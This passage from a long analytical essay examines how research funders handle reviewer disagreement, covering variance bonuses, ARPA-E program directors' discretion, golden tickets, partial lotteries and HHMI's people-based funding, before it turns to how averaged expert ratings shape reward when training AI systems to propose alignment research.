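Applying the rate to panels of three would cause another problem, because past a certain point a lower score from one reviewer would raise the proposal's total. Scores of 9, 9 and 7 have a mean of 8.3 and a variance of 1.3, so adding a tenth of the variance gives about 8.5. If the third score is 4, the total falls to 8.2. If it is 1, the mean falls to 6.3 but the variance rises to 21.3, and the total is about 8.5 again. This would give applicants a reason to provoke harsh critics. Adding half the standard deviation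 instead avoids this problem on a panel of three, but that bonus is much larger than the scientists wanted.

Carson and colleagues suggest a simpler approximation that uses variance only to break ties. In the mock NIH review, five applications near the 80th percentile had the same mean of 7, but their variances ranged from 0.7 to 4.7. A funder with money for one of them could choose the most divisive without passing over any application with a higher mean. If the disagreement was only noise, that choice would be no worse on average than choosing among the five at random.

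## Does letting one person overrule the average find better research?

Some funders let one person overrule the scores. Unlike a formula that rewards disagreement, which treats every divided panel alike, that person can read the reviews and find out why a panel is divided. Staff at ARPA-E, the US energy research agency, have funded many low-scoring projects this way, with no clear loss in short-term results. But nobody has shown that they find more breakthroughs than a ranking by mean score would.

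### Program directors at ARPA-E

Congress created ARPA-E in 2007 to develop energy technologies too uncertain for industry to pursue alone, and modeled it on DARPA, a military research agency. ARPA-E hires technical experts as program directors for three-year terms. Each designs a program around a technical target, such as a much cheaper battery for electric cars, and invites proposals. Outside reviewers score each full proposal from 1 to 5 on four criteria, and applicants can reply to the criticism. The program director then recommends which proposals to fund, and the head of the agency nearly always agrees.

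ARPA-E collects reviewers' scores but doesn't have to follow them, so researchers can compare the proposals it chose with those it would have chosen by score alone. Goldstein and Kearney (2024) did this in *Uncertainty and Individual Discretion in Allocating Research Funds* for 1,216 proposals from 2009 to 2015, which had an average of three reviews each. The agency chose 31 percent of them.

Program directors did pay attention to the mean, or at least tended to agree with it. Each extra point of mean score raised a proposal's chance of selection by 19 percentage points, less than half the increase that strict ranking would have produced. Among proposals to the same program with the same mean, directors were more likely to choose those on which reviewers disagreed. An extra point of standard deviation raised the chance by 14 percentage points, compared with 25 for an extra point of mean score.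 Directors therefore chose roughly as if they had added half the standard deviation to the mean, a much larger bonus for disagreement than the biomedical scientists in Carson and colleagues' experiment wanted. The 14-point estimate is imprecise, with a 95 percent interval from about 1 to 27.

When Goldstein and Kearney considered a proposal's highest and lowest scores together, an extra point on the highest raised its chance of selection by 16 percentage points, while an extra point on the lowest raised it by 3, which was not statistically significant. Directors seemed to want at least one reviewer to rate a proposal highly, and didn't seem to be put off by a harsh critic.

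The preference for disagreement is the less certain of these results. It was no longer statistically significant when Goldstein and Kearney dropped proposals with fewer than three reviews. The preference may still be real, since a smaller sample makes estimates less precise, but two scores measure disagreement so poorly that one would hope to see it in the remaining proposals. The preference for a high top score was more robust. It was weak across the full sample once the analysis included the median score, but it grew stronger without the proposals that had few reviews. With two reviewers, the median is always halfway between the highest and lowest scores, so those proposals can't show which of the three a director was responding to.

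### Why did directors overrule the scores?

Directors may simply have been correcting reviewers' mistakes. ARPA-E staff told Goldstein and Kearney that a director might discount a reviewer who was far from their own field or who tended to give especially low scores. Directors also saw applicants' replies, which the scores don't reflect. A director who ignores a score of 1 because the reviewer misread the proposal will appear to favor disagreement, even if they care only about quality. Goldstein and Kearney stress that their results are correlations and that directors may have based their decisions on something else.

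The directors also wanted variety. The battery program chose nine of its 74 full proposals, including projects on new electrode materials, new manufacturing processes and batteries without lithium. If the five highest-scoring proposals all rely on the same material, a director may prefer to fund two of them and spend the remaining money on other approaches. Outside reviewers couldn't easily make this judgment, because each typically reviewed only about six proposals. The judgment also has little to do with whether reviewers disagreed about a proposal.

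The evidence that directors favored novelty is thin. Goldstein and Kearney searched the reviews for fifteen words and found that directors were more likely to choose proposals that reviewers called "creative", even at the same mean score. If one of three reviewers used the word, the chance of selection was about 13 percentage points higher. But only 2 percent of reviews contained it, and when fifteen words are tested, at least one will show an association that strong by chance roughly one time in ten. The much more common word "novel" made almost no difference to selection.

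A director's willingness to take risks probably depends on the terms of the job as well as the power to overrule reviewers. Goldstein and Kearney point out that program directors cannot make a career at ARPA-E, so they gain little from a record of safe choices. National Science Foundation staff were free to fund high-risk proposals but left most of their money for them unspent. The National Academies' *An Assessment of ARPA-E* (2017) credits the agency's culture, including its tolerance of failure, along with the directors' independence. A funder that copied only the independence might still get cautious decisions.

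### How did the projects turn out?

Goldstein and Kearney followed 165 projects that had ended by December 2015, on which ARPA-E spent $393 million. For each program, they ranked the proposals by mean score and set a cutoff that would have funded as many as the director did. Of the funded projects, 55 percent fell below the cutoff. Ranking proposals by their highest individual score would still have excluded 47 percent, so directors weren't just adopting the favorites of enthusiastic reviewers. In many cases the director was probably the project's main champion.

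The table compares projects below the mean-score cutoff with those above it, after adjusting for program, organization type and award size. "Commercial progress" includes private investment, a government partnership, a new company or a product.

| Early result | Share of all projects | Difference for low-scoring projects | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one publication | 45% | −5.5 points | −20 to 9 |
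| At least one patent application | 42% | 2.6 points | −20 to 25 |
| Commercial progress | 32% | 3.1 points | −14 to 20 |
| At least one of the three | 75% | 4.2 points | −10 to 18 |
| All three | 8% | −1.6 points | −16 to 13 |

The low-scoring projects did about as well as the others, but the intervals are wide enough to include a substantial difference in either direction. Projects with an unusually low minimum score were 14 percentage points less likely to lead to a patent application, which might mean some harsh critics were right. But Goldstein and Kearney ran fifteen such comparisons, so one result like this would not be surprising by chance alone.

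Equal results could mean that directors picked the best of the low-scoring proposals, or that neither the scores nor the directors could predict which projects would publish or patent. Telling these apart would require knowing how the high-scoring proposals that directors rejected would have done, because each low-scoring project took the place of one of them. ARPA-E didn't fund those proposals, so they have no results to compare.

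The data also can't reveal breakthroughs, because even the oldest projects had begun only about six years before the study period ended, and Goldstein and Kearney expect any transformation of the energy system to take decades. The sample is too small as well. Suppose 2 percent of projects chosen by score eventually transform an industry. The 91 or so low-scoring projects would include about two such successes at that rate and about four if discretion doubled it, and luck could easily produce that difference.

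Earlier work by Goldstein and others found that ARPA-E projects did well on patents and publications compared with other research funded by the Department of Energy. But ARPA-E differs from the rest of the department in more than how it selects projects. According to the National Academies, its directors change budgets, milestones and timelines while a project is running. That management could explain the better results, and a director might also work harder to rescue a project they had chosen against reviewers' advice.

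### Golden tickets in Denmark

Golden tickets limit how often a reviewer can overrule the average. *Wildcard in the review panel* (Feliciani, 2026) describes a version in which each reviewer gets one ticket per funding call. A reviewer can give a 9 to every proposal they like, but using the ticket on one proposal means they can't use it on another.

The best-known example is the Villum Experiment, a program for risky ideas run by the Villum Foundation, a private Danish funder. The foundation worries that panels that decide by consensus will exclude some breakthrough ideas because they seem unripe, risky or naive at first. Since 2017, it has instead had reviewers assess proposals independently, without knowing who the applicants are, and each reviewer can choose one proposal for support whatever scores the others give it (Aarhus University, *A study of the influence of blind peer review*).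 Reviewers do not discuss the proposals as a panel (Madsen, Mongeon and Schneider, 2025, *Gender Disparity in Funding Rates in Double-Blind Grant Peer Review*).

This protects a lone supporter from pressure to conform, but it may also waste tickets. Reviewers who work independently can't be sure whether the others will reject their favorite proposal, so they may use a ticket on one that would have won funding anyway. A funder could avoid this by letting reviewers use their tickets after seeing the ranking, but they might then lose confidence in a favorite that nobody else liked.

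Researchers have studied the program mostly through the people who won its grants. Wang reports that Bloch and colleagues (2026) used interviews and surveys to examine how grantees perceive risk. For *Fun and less fun funding*, Kjær and Høg (2023) interviewed 24 recipients, according to Aarhus University. They found that the grant's conditions felt less intrusive to recipients than those of mainstream grants. Without being prompted, the scientists contrasted "fun" research under the Villum grant with "less fun" research under ordinary ones.

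People who feel free to explore may well take more risks, but their accounts don't show that golden tickets select better projects. Winners have reason to think well of a program that chose them. The program also combines tickets with anonymous applications and unusually light conditions, so even excellent results wouldn't show which of these helped. It would be more useful to compare projects that needed a ticket with projects that the same program funded on their scores.

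### The National Science Foundation's plans

The US National Science Foundation (NSF) may soon use golden tickets on a larger scale. Its technology directorate described the idea in 2023. NSF's *FY 2027 Budget Request to Congress* (2026) proposes a trial "to make bolder bets on novel ideas", run by a new metascience unit that would study how to fund research. In July 2026, a White House report on science policy also recommended golden tickets. COSSA's *White House Issues ‘Golden Age of Science’ Report and 2028 Research Priorities* says the technology directorate is already piloting them.

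In August, NSF said it was testing ways to find unconventional proposals that panels might not advance by consensus, as part of changes to peer review announced the previous winter. It also promised to assess whether new review methods improve the quality and ambition of the results. In September, the head of the agency, Brian Stone, wrote to researchers about a new Office of Metascience. The short version of the letter that NSF published says the office will expand what works and end what doesn't, but does not mention golden tickets.

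These general commitments are sensible, but Wang notes that the golden-ticket proposal does not include an evaluation of outcomes. When Wang simulated a ticket on rejected conference papers, it did no better than a lottery, which is a good reason to design the evaluation before handing out many tickets.

NSF could test golden tickets by pairing each proposal that needs one to get funded with the proposal it would displace, usually the lowest-scoring one above the funding line. A coin toss would decide which of the two gets the money. After a few hundred tosses, the agency would have a random sample of each kind and could compare their results without knowing how the unfunded projects would have done. Supporters of golden tickets might dislike losing half of them, but without this comparison a few famous successes could make the tickets look better than they are.

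What a ticket displaces depends on how much money is available. Zhang (2026) reports in *Trump Proposes Deep Research Cuts, New Icebreaker for NSF* that the administration asked Congress to cut NSF's budget by 54 percent. Congress had rejected a similar cut the year before. Under the proposed budget, NSF expected to award 2,100 research grants in fiscal year 2027, down from 5,800 two years earlier. Suppose each of a panel's ten reviewers has a ticket. If the panel can fund forty proposals, tickets could decide at most a quarter of its grants. If it can fund only fifteen, tickets could decide two-thirds, and the displaced proposals would have higher scores.

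### The Survival and Flourishing Fund

The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which supports AI safety work, gives a single supporter influence without using tickets. It recommends grants from a small number of philanthropists, chiefly Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype. The fund says its allocation process generally favors applicants that at least one evaluator is excited to fund over applicants that every evaluator finds acceptable.

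The fund's evaluators, called recommenders, each estimate how valuable an applicant's first dollars would be and how that value falls as the applicant receives more. The philanthropists decide in a similar way how much of their money each recommender should direct. A computer simulation then divides the money in small steps, with each recommender's share going to the applicants whose next dollars that recommender values most, so the fund doesn't average the recommenders' estimates. Recommenders discuss the applicants and can revise their estimates before the results are final, and the philanthropists can make their own adjustments.

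Suppose four recommenders each direct $1 million. One thinks a small research group is the best use of $400,000, and the other three would give it nothing. The group still gets the $400,000. If the recommenders had instead scored the group 9, 1, 1 and 1, its mean of 3 would have ranked it below an applicant that all four considered mediocre.

Under this system, the three skeptics can't veto the grant, though they may persuade its supporter not to fund it. Funding it leaves the supporter with less to give other applicants, which is a reason not to exaggerate its value. But recommenders also have a reason to hold back from popular applicants, because if someone else funds them, more money is left for the recommenders' own favorites. The fund's account explains how one enthusiast can secure a grant, but it doesn't show whether such grants turn out better than those with broad support.

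### One person's errors

The simplest objection to discretion is that one person can make errors that an average would have corrected. In the earlier example, reviewers all judge the same quality, their errors are independent, and the average proposal has a quality of 5. If a funder selects the top tenth of proposals by the mean of three reviewers' scores, the chosen projects will average about 6.3 in quality. If a director who is no more accurate than one reviewer ignores the scores and chooses alone, the projects will average about 6.0. If the director instead averages their own score with the other three, the projects will average about 6.4.

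To match the three reviewers alone, the director would need to make errors a little over half the size of a reviewer's. ARPA-E's directors might be that accurate, since they design the program, read all the reviews and see how applicants respond. A panel member with a golden ticket seems less likely to be, since they may know no more than the others. The comparison would change if the ticket holder were the only person who understood the method.

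Malenko and colleagues warn that champions may also push pet projects. Goldstein and Kearney found that some ARPA-E directors wanted a mix of safe and risky projects, while others preferred all their projects to be risky. Each director made too few decisions for the researchers to separate personal taste from good judgment.

ARPA-E tries to control this by encouraging staff to challenge one another. Several former directors told the National Academies that when they pitched a new program, the worst thing that could happen was for nobody to challenge it. This is a useful check on whole programs, and a funder could apply it to single grants by requiring champions to answer the strongest criticism in writing, while still letting them make the decision.

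### Favoritism and prestige

A person who can ignore the scores can also favor friends. *Negotiating science funding* (Medeuov, Rodionova and colleagues, 2025) examined 4,488 applications to a 2017 grant competition in Kazakhstan. Anonymous experts scored the applications, then panels of local science managers chose the winners. The scores explained little about who won. The most important factor was how close an applicant's organization was to the people making the decisions.

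Scores also explained only a small part of ARPA-E's choices. A weak link between scores and funding can therefore reflect either bold judgment or favoritism, and telling them apart requires looking at who benefits. Goldstein and Kearney removed identifying details from their data to protect applicants, so their study does not test whether personal connections helped. They found that selection was related to reviewers' scores for technical merit and potential impact, but had little or no relationship to scores for an applicant's qualifications. This suggests that directors were paying attention to the ideas, though an applicant can have good connections without impressive qualifications.

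Discretion at NIH has sometimes benefited one group with no visible benefit to another. NIH calls awards made out of rank order exception pay. *Racial inequity in grant funding from the US National Institutes of Health* examines applications ranked between the 35th and 59th percentiles, where 1 is best. In its sample, NIH funded about 119 such applications from white investigators and none from Black investigators.

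The zero could be due to chance. Black investigators submitted about 1.5 percent of all applications. With the same share of these awards, they would be expected to receive about two, and they would receive none by chance about one time in six. According to the article, the small numbers also make the disparity relatively easy to fix, because institutes could use the same discretion to fund more Black applicants. Whether or not chance explains the zero, funders should publish who benefits from exceptions, since an overall success rate can hide this kind of disparity. This matters more now that NIH has told its institutes to stop relying on score cutoffs.

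Ibrahim and colleagues used ICLR's public records to test for prestige in more detail, studying 10,416 borderline papers from 2019 to 2025. At the same reviewer scores, area chairs accepted papers without an author from a top-25 institution slightly less often, by 0.5 to 1.6 percentage points. The gap appeared again in 2026.

Review at ICLR is supposed to be anonymous, but authors may post a paper publicly before the decision, which can let chairs identify them. The gap was 3.4 points among papers whose authors could be identified this way and 0.2 points among the others. Chairs may therefore have been using the authors' institutions as a clue to quality.

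An author's prestige might be an accurate clue to a paper's quality. If chairs had held less prestigious authors to a higher standard, those authors' accepted papers should have done better later than those of more prestigious authors, and so should their rejected papers. Ibrahim and colleagues looked at citations, disruption, two kinds of novelty and where rejected papers eventually appeared, and found no evidence of a higher standard. But they point out that their test can miss chairs who rely on prestige and are right on average.

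Such a chair shrinks each paper's score toward the average for its institution, much as a cautious funder might shrink an unconventional proposal's score toward the average for unconventional work. This can improve decisions overall but still harm an excellent paper from an unknown laboratory. If the paper is also unconventional, the chair may mark it down for both reasons. Hiding applicants' names, as the Villum Experiment does, removes much of the problem. Hiding names would be harder at ARPA-E, which is partly paying for the team's ability to build the technology.

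### Political direction

The person who can overrule reviewers may also have political aims. An executive order of August 7, 2025 requires US agencies to appoint senior officials to review discretionary grants. In *The Executive Orders Blocking Your NIH Grant*, Ginexi quotes the order's instruction that these officials not "routinely defer to the recommendations of others" and that they use their independent judgment. Ginexi concludes that political appointees can override scientific peer review.

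An appointee under this order, like an ARPA-E program director, receives expert advice but doesn't have to follow it. But ARPA-E hires its directors for their technical knowledge and gives them a technical target, while the order gives the power to political appointees. Evidence that engineers can choose good battery projects against reviewers' advice is therefore a weak basis for predicting how well appointees would choose.

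In June 2026, NSF proposed revising its grant rules to match a government-wide regulation that the White House budget office had proposed in May, according to a letter to the agency from House Science Committee Democrats (2026). In September, Tonko (2026), a Democratic member of Congress, and other signatories wrote that the revision would let political ideology rather than evidence drive research. These warnings come from the administration's opponents and concern proposed rules; they are not findings about grants. Lawmakers have also asked whether the White House already takes part in NSF's decisions. At a July hearing, the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, said he was not aware of his office's staff doing so, according to AERA's *OSTP Releases “Science* (2026).

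The administration thus supports both golden tickets and review by appointees. A scientist who misuses a golden ticket wastes at most one grant, but an appointee who can refuse grants could block a whole line of research, even if a reviewer strongly supported it. If NSF adopts golden tickets, it will have to decide whether a proposal that wins one still needs an appointee's approval. If approval is required, the unconventional proposals that the ticket was meant to protect may be the most at risk, since a low average score would give the appointee an easy reason to refuse.

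## Do lotteries, or funding people instead of projects, protect unusual work?

Nobody can use a fair random draw to favor friends or political allies, and a draw is as likely to pick an unconventional proposal as a conventional one. Several funders now award some of their grants this way, usually through a partial lottery in which reviewers score the proposals first and only those that pass a quality check can win. Most of these funders, including the British Academy and New Zealand's Health Research Council, then draw all their winners from the proposals that passed, as Goldberg, Fanti and Shah (2025) note in *A Principled Approach to Randomized Selection under Uncertainty*. The Swiss National Science Foundation instead rejects the clearly weak proposals, funds the clearly strong ones and draws lots among the rest until the money runs out.

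### A proposal has to reach the draw

Suppose a funder has three reviewers score each of 100 proposals and can afford 20 grants. It funds the ten proposals with a mean of 6.7 or more, rejects the 60 with a mean below 5.3 and draws ten winners from the other 30. A proposal with scores of 9, 7 and 2 averages 6. It would miss the funding line of about 6.1 under strict ranking, but the draw gives it a one in three chance. A proposal with scores of 8, 6 and 1 averages 5, so the funder rejects it before the draw, although it would have entered the draw if the lowest score had been a 2.

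A partial lottery therefore helps near misses whether or not reviewers disagreed about them. A proposal with scores of 6, 6 and 6 has the same chance as one with 9, 7 and 2. The lottery hurts some proposals that divided reviewers, such as one with scores of 9, 8 and 2, which would win under strict ranking but has only a one in three chance in the draw. The more common design draws all 20 winners from the 40 proposals with a mean of 5.3 or more. That would give each of the 40 an even chance but still leave out the proposal with scores of 8, 6 and 1.

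If the funder drew 20 winners from all 100 proposals, each would have a one in five chance, including the one with scores of 8, 6 and 1. But if the scores are informative, this would lower the average quality of the funded projects. In the earlier example, where reviewers' errors are independent and the average proposal has a quality of 5, funding the 20 top-ranked proposals gives an average quality of about 6.1. Funding the top ten automatically and drawing ten from the next 30 gives 5.9, drawing all 20 from the top 40 gives 5.7, and drawing from all 100 gives 5.0.

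*Mavericks and Lotteries* (Avin, 2018) reviews the argument for a wider draw, which is that reviewers' errors are not independent. Reviewers judge a proposal by what their field already knows, so they may all undervalue ideas far from earlier successes. If a funder always follows their advice, nobody explores those ideas. Some models of scientific communities suggest that random funding could uncover more significant truths than peer review. But the models are abstract, and a funder would need to know how badly its own reviewers judge unfamiliar ideas to apply them.

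Extending the example slightly shows how much the type of lottery matters. Suppose ten of the 100 proposals are unconventional and just as good as the others, but every reviewer scores them a point too low. On average, strict ranking would fund 0.6 of them, the two partial lotteries 0.7 and 0.9, and the full draw 2. Avin's argument therefore supports drawing from nearly all proposals much more than it supports the draws most funders hold, which only well-scored proposals can enter.

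A funder can also hold the draw before the review. The German Foundation for Innovation in Higher Education asked applicants for an outline of no more than 1,500 characters and drew lots before any peer review, according to Times Higher Education's *Adding lottery to funding process ‘improves women’s success rates’* (2025). Reviewers can still reject an odd idea that is drawn, but it competes with fewer proposals. If a draw cuts 100 proposals to 30 and the funder can support ten, a drawn proposal needs to rank in the top third instead of the top tenth, so one low score is less likely to rule it out.

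The Austrian Science Fund (FWF) combines a partial lottery with a way of flagging proposals that divide reviewers in its 1000 Ideas program, which gives small grants for risky research. *Process and Impact Evaluation of FWF's 1000 Ideas program* (Vingre, Machado and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure. Two board members score each anonymous proposal from 1 to 5. Proposals that average about 4 or more go to an international jury, which selects some for funding and names others as worthy of funding. The fund then draws a similar number of winners by lottery from the second list. If a proposal averages less than 4 but its two scores differ by more than two points, such as 5 and 2, the fund puts it in a separate group. About ten of the 220 proposals in one recent call were in that group. Jury members may review these and other low-scoring proposals, but they don't have to.

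### Choosing the middle band

Heyard, Ott and colleagues (2021), in *Rethinking the Funding Line at the Swiss National Science Foundation*, use the uncertainty in the scores to decide which proposals enter the draw. They start with a statistical model that separates a proposal's quality from its assessors' harshness and from chance. The model gives the probability that any one proposal is better than any other, and from these probabilities they calculate each proposal's expected rank:

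expected rank = 1 + the sum, over all other proposals, of the probability that the other one is better

If a proposal has a 90 percent chance of being worse than one rival, 50 percent for a second and 20 percent for a third, its expected rank is 1 + 0.9 + 0.5 + 0.2, or 2.6. The team also calculates a range that has a 50 percent chance of containing the proposal's true rank. If there is money for seven grants, the team sets a provisional funding line at the seventh-best expected rank. Proposals whose range includes the line enter the draw, unless there is enough money for all of them.

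Heyard and colleagues tried this on five panels that awarded fellowships to junior researchers in February 2020. In medicine, the panel discussed 14 proposals and could fund seven. The method would fund five, reject five and draw two winners from the remaining four. In the science and engineering panel, it would also draw two winners from four proposals. The other three panels would need no draw, so chance would decide only four of the 32 fellowships. The team calls the 50 percent range a political choice, made to keep the draws small. A wider range would put more proposals into the draws.

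Most unsuccessful applicants would never have reached a lottery. Two referees scored each of the 181 proposals submitted to the five panels, and the foundation sorted them into "fund", "discuss" and "reject". The panels then discussed 79. With only two referees per proposal, one hostile referee could badly hurt its chances before the panel met.

Disagreement also does less to get a proposal into this draw than the word "uncertainty" suggests. The team recommends a simple version of the model, which assumes that chance affects scores equally on every proposal. A divided panel therefore doesn't make a proposal's range wider. The team's more complicated versions allow the spread to differ, but with a small panel it would be hard to estimate. (In simulations, the simple version ranked proposals more accurately than plain averages did, with a mean squared error of 3.7 against 4.3. That gain comes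 from better ranking and has nothing to do with the draw.)

Goldberg and colleagues object to the Swiss method on more basic grounds. If a funder trusts its model's probabilities, drawing lots can't improve its expected results. The expected value of a draw is an average over the possible selections, and some selection must be at least as good as that average, so the funder might as well choose that one.

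They therefore assume a funder that knows only a range for each proposal's quality, not which values in the range are more likely. If two ranges overlap, either proposal could be better. Their method, MERIT, sets each proposal's chance of selection so that the expected number of truly top proposals among the winners is as high as possible under the worst ranking the ranges allow.

Suppose a funder has two grants and three proposals: A with a range of 7 to 9, B with 5 to 8 and C with 4 to 6. A is certainly better than C, so it must be among the best two, and MERIT always funds it. Either B or C could be the other. If the funder picks B, it may fund only one of the best two. If it tosses a coin between B and C, it can expect to fund 1.5 of the best two, whatever the true ranking. The Swiss rule would fund A and B without a draw, assuming the best estimates are in the middle of the ranges.

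The coin toss guards against the worst case without considering how likely that case is. If every value within a range were equally likely, B would be better than C 11 times out of 12. In tests on synthetic data modeled on Swiss grants and machine-learning conferences, MERIT did about as well as existing methods on average and better in the worst case, so guarding against the worst case may usually reduce average performance only slightly.

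The choice of range matters more for divided proposals. Goldberg and colleagues mention a simple option, which is to use the lowest and highest scores. The proposal with scores of 8, 6 and 1 would then have a range of 1 to 8, and the funder couldn't rule it out. One with three 5s would have no range and would lose to anything clearly above 5. This is the only version of the lottery considered here that reliably gives a lone supporter some influence. But three scores often differ widely by chance, so many of the proposals it helped would be ordinary ones with a generous reviewer. A proposal with scores of 9, 9 and 3 could also lose a grant it would have won on its average.

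### Fairness and cost

Most trials have measured who applies and who wins. The UK Natural Environment Research Council's *Analysis of the influence of the partial randomisation intervention* (2025) examined about 600 applications from 2023 and 2024 to a program that uses a lottery to choose among proposals in its second-highest tier. White applicants' success rate was about 9 percentage points higher than that of other applicants. A more typical draw would have left a gap of about 12 points, so the improvement was luck, and another draw could have widened the gap instead. Even a draw among all fundable proposals could not have reduced such gaps much, because they mostly arise when reviewers sort proposals into tiers. The draw couldn't help the handful of applicants under 30, because none of them reached it. It also couldn't help unusual ideas if reviewers put them in the lower tiers.

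A draw may have more effect on who applies. The British Academy began drawing lots in 2022 for grants of up to £10,000 in the humanities and social sciences. Thomas, Barnett and Emond (2025), in *Did the switch to using partial randomisation at The British Academy change ...*, compared the program with the academy's fellowships before and after the switch. They found that about 500 more people applied each year, and that applications rose disproportionately among Asian and British Asian people. They suggest that a broader pool could bring a greater diversity of ideas, but they measured applicants' characteristics, not the content of their proposals. Having more applicants also lowers each one's odds unless the budget grows.

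In the German trial, women's chance of success rose by almost a quarter. The researchers who studied the trial say an early draw can also cut costs, which is plausible because most applicants never have to write a full proposal. A late draw saves applicants much less. In a survey of applicants for New Zealand's lottery grants, cited by Vingre and colleagues, 75 percent said the draw had made no difference to the time they spent. A late draw may still save panels some time, because they no longer have to rank proposals they can barely tell apart.

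Applicants mostly accept lotteries in programs for risky research, though winners are more likely to accept them. Among those who answered the question, 81 percent of winners and 57 percent of unsuccessful applicants called a lottery acceptable for Austria's 1000 Ideas program. About half of each group also thought it made the fund more likely to choose weak projects.

### Did lotteries change the research?

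New Zealand's council created its lottery grants to protect unusual work. It explained in the NZ Herald that highly innovative applications had consistently missed its funding threshold because reviewers found them too risky or unconventional. But 69 percent of the surveyed applicants said the draw hadn't changed how they approached their application. If the grants attract bolder ideas, that may be more because the council asks for them than because it uses a draw.

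The Volkswagen Foundation, a private German funder, set up a better test. During a trial, its jury chose some projects and the foundation drew 15 to 20 more by lot from the same pool of acceptable applications. It didn't tell the winners how it had selected them. Comparing the two groups' later results would show how much the jury's choices improved on the quality check alone. But the findings that Vingre and colleagues cite from this trial are about applicants' opinions. Most of the evidence from Switzerland and Britain is also about procedures and applicants, not the research itself.

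The Austrian evaluation does cover research, and its boldest claim is that the lottery makes the fund more likely to support applicants with novel records. Vingre and colleagues measured novelty by how widely applicants' earlier papers drew on different fields. Among proposals in the draw, applicants who scored one standard deviation higher on this measure had a chance of winning that was 10.5 percentage points higher. Among proposals outside it, their chance was 2 points lower.

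A fair draw can remove a jury's preference for conventional applicants, but it can't favor unconventional ones, so the 10.5 points must come from luck or from how the team assembled its data. The team kept only the first successful application from people who eventually won, which could distort a comparison of winners and losers. According to the evaluation itself, few projects entered the draw and the estimates are only indicative.

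The results for the whole program are more believable. After winning, scientists drew on a wider mix of fields than unsuccessful applicants did, by about a sixth of a standard deviation. The winners' average citations did not clearly change. Of those who could already say whether their original approach had failed, 38 percent said it had.

Citations to papers by 1000 Ideas winners also varied more than those to papers by winners in the fund's ordinary grant program, with standard deviations of 3.0 and 2.5 after adjustments. Vingre and colleagues attribute this to the 1000 Ideas funding. But the standard deviations for unsuccessful applicants to the two programs were almost the same as for the winners, also 3.0 and 2.5. Although the difference between the two unsuccessful groups was not statistically significant, its size suggests that much of the extra variation comes from who applies to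 1000 Ideas.

None of these results separates the effect of the lottery from the effects of anonymous review, small grants and a jury that was looking for risk. The evaluation's outcome comparisons combine the jury's choices with the draw's winners. Comparing the draw's winners with its losers would show what the money achieved, and comparing its winners with the jury's choices would show whether the jury could pick better projects. Until someone makes these comparisons with enough projects, nobody will know whether the draw finds better research than the jury would.

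### Funding people

A funder can also judge scientists instead of individual projects. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI), a US charity, appoints biomedical scientists for several years and lets them change direction without asking a panel to approve each new idea.

In *Incentives and Creativity* (2011), Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso compared 73 scientists whom HHMI appointed from 1993 to 1995 with NIH-funded scientists who had won prestigious early-career prizes. They followed the HHMI scientists' work through 2006. NIH grants had short review cycles and goals set in advance, and they were hard to renew after a project failed. HHMI tolerated early failure and rewarded long-term success.

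The team used each scientist's earlier record to estimate the probability of an HHMI appointment, then gave more weight to the comparison scientists who had looked most like future appointees. It also compared changes over time, so if an appointee had already been publishing twice as many papers as a similar scientist, only growth in that gap after the appointment counted in HHMI's favor.

HHMI investigators published 39 percent more papers than the comparison group and 96 percent more papers in the top 1 percent for citations. They also moved into new topics more often. But they had more flops too. They published 35 percent more papers that, after adjusting for age, were cited less than their own least-cited work from before the appointment.

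The increase in flops, often taken as a sign of bolder research, is about what one would expect from scientists who publish 39 percent more papers. As a share of their papers, flops hardly changed, while top papers became about 40 percent more common. Projects that never led to a paper don't appear in either count, so the true failure rate could still have risen.

It is hard to say which part of the HHMI program produced these gains, because it gave investigators longer terms, more tolerance of failure, more generous funding and a prestigious appointment all at once. NIH scientists might have done as well with only the larger budget or only the longer grant. HHMI's selectors may also have noticed promise that didn't show in publication records, in which case the scientists they chose would have done better anyway. Matching scientists on those records can't rule this out.

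HHMI could test the last explanation by choosing among its finalists by lottery and following both winners and losers. To tell the other explanations apart, a funder would have to vary one condition at a time, for instance by giving some scientists seven years of funding and others three, with the same money per year.

Experts still have to choose which people to fund. HHMI's appointees were already highly regarded, so the study provides little evidence about scientists whose work had divided their colleagues. Selectors who rely on past work may turn such people away. European Research Council panels, for example, were less likely to select applicants with highly novel papers than similar applicants without them. A rejected scientist can lose support for every idea at once and may have to wait years for another chance.

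## What happens when expert ratings train AI systems that do alignment research?

Ratings used to train an AI system change which ideas it proposes, and a developer may have thousands of copies of that system doing research.

### How ratings become reward

Suppose a developer is training a language model to propose alignment research. The model writes several proposals for the same request, experts score them, and each proposal's average score becomes its reward. A training algorithm then adjusts the model to make the proposals that scored better than the rest of their batch more likely and the others less likely. The developer repeats this many thousands of times.

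No group of experts can read that many proposals, so developers usually collect a limited number of ratings, train a reward model to predict them, and use it to score the rest. A reward model trained to minimize squared error will learn to predict roughly the average score for each kind of proposal.

Training often includes a penalty for moving far from the starting model. Matrenok, Menet and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training*, build on a standard result about where such training ends up if it works perfectly:

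new probability ∝ starting probability × exp(reward / β)

The number β sets the strength of the penalty. If one proposal's reward is a point higher than another's, training multiplies the odds of the higher-reward proposal relative to the other by exp(1/β), which is about 2.7 when β is 1 and 150 when β is 0.2.

### Two schools and one average

Alignment researchers disagree about whether AI systems that learn from checkable problems will become good at uncheckable ones. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the UK's AI Security Institute, describes research tasks that have no clear criteria for success and on which human judgment is systematically flawed. One such task is deciding how much an experiment on a small model reveals about a far more capable one. It cites a 2026 interview with Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive,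 for the suggestion that training on a widening range of mostly checkable tasks will carry over to other kinds of work.

Bowkis and colleagues doubt that models' skill at tasks people can judge reliably will carry over to tasks they can't. The fact that models already write well is weak evidence that it will, because people can judge writing reliably, so developers could train for it directly. They can't do that for a task on which the judges are unreliable.

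Imagine that proposals of type X would train an AI researcher on checkable problems and then trust it with uncheckable ones. Optimists about this approach give them an 8 and skeptics give them a 2. Proposals of type Y would build a better test for a familiar fault, such as flattering users, and both schools give them a 6. (The scores are invented.)

A funder with ten places can choose to support seven Y proposals and three X proposals. Even a funder that ranks strictly by mean score will probably support some X proposals by luck. If the field is evenly split and each proposal gets two random reviewers, an X proposal will get two optimists a quarter of the time and average 8.

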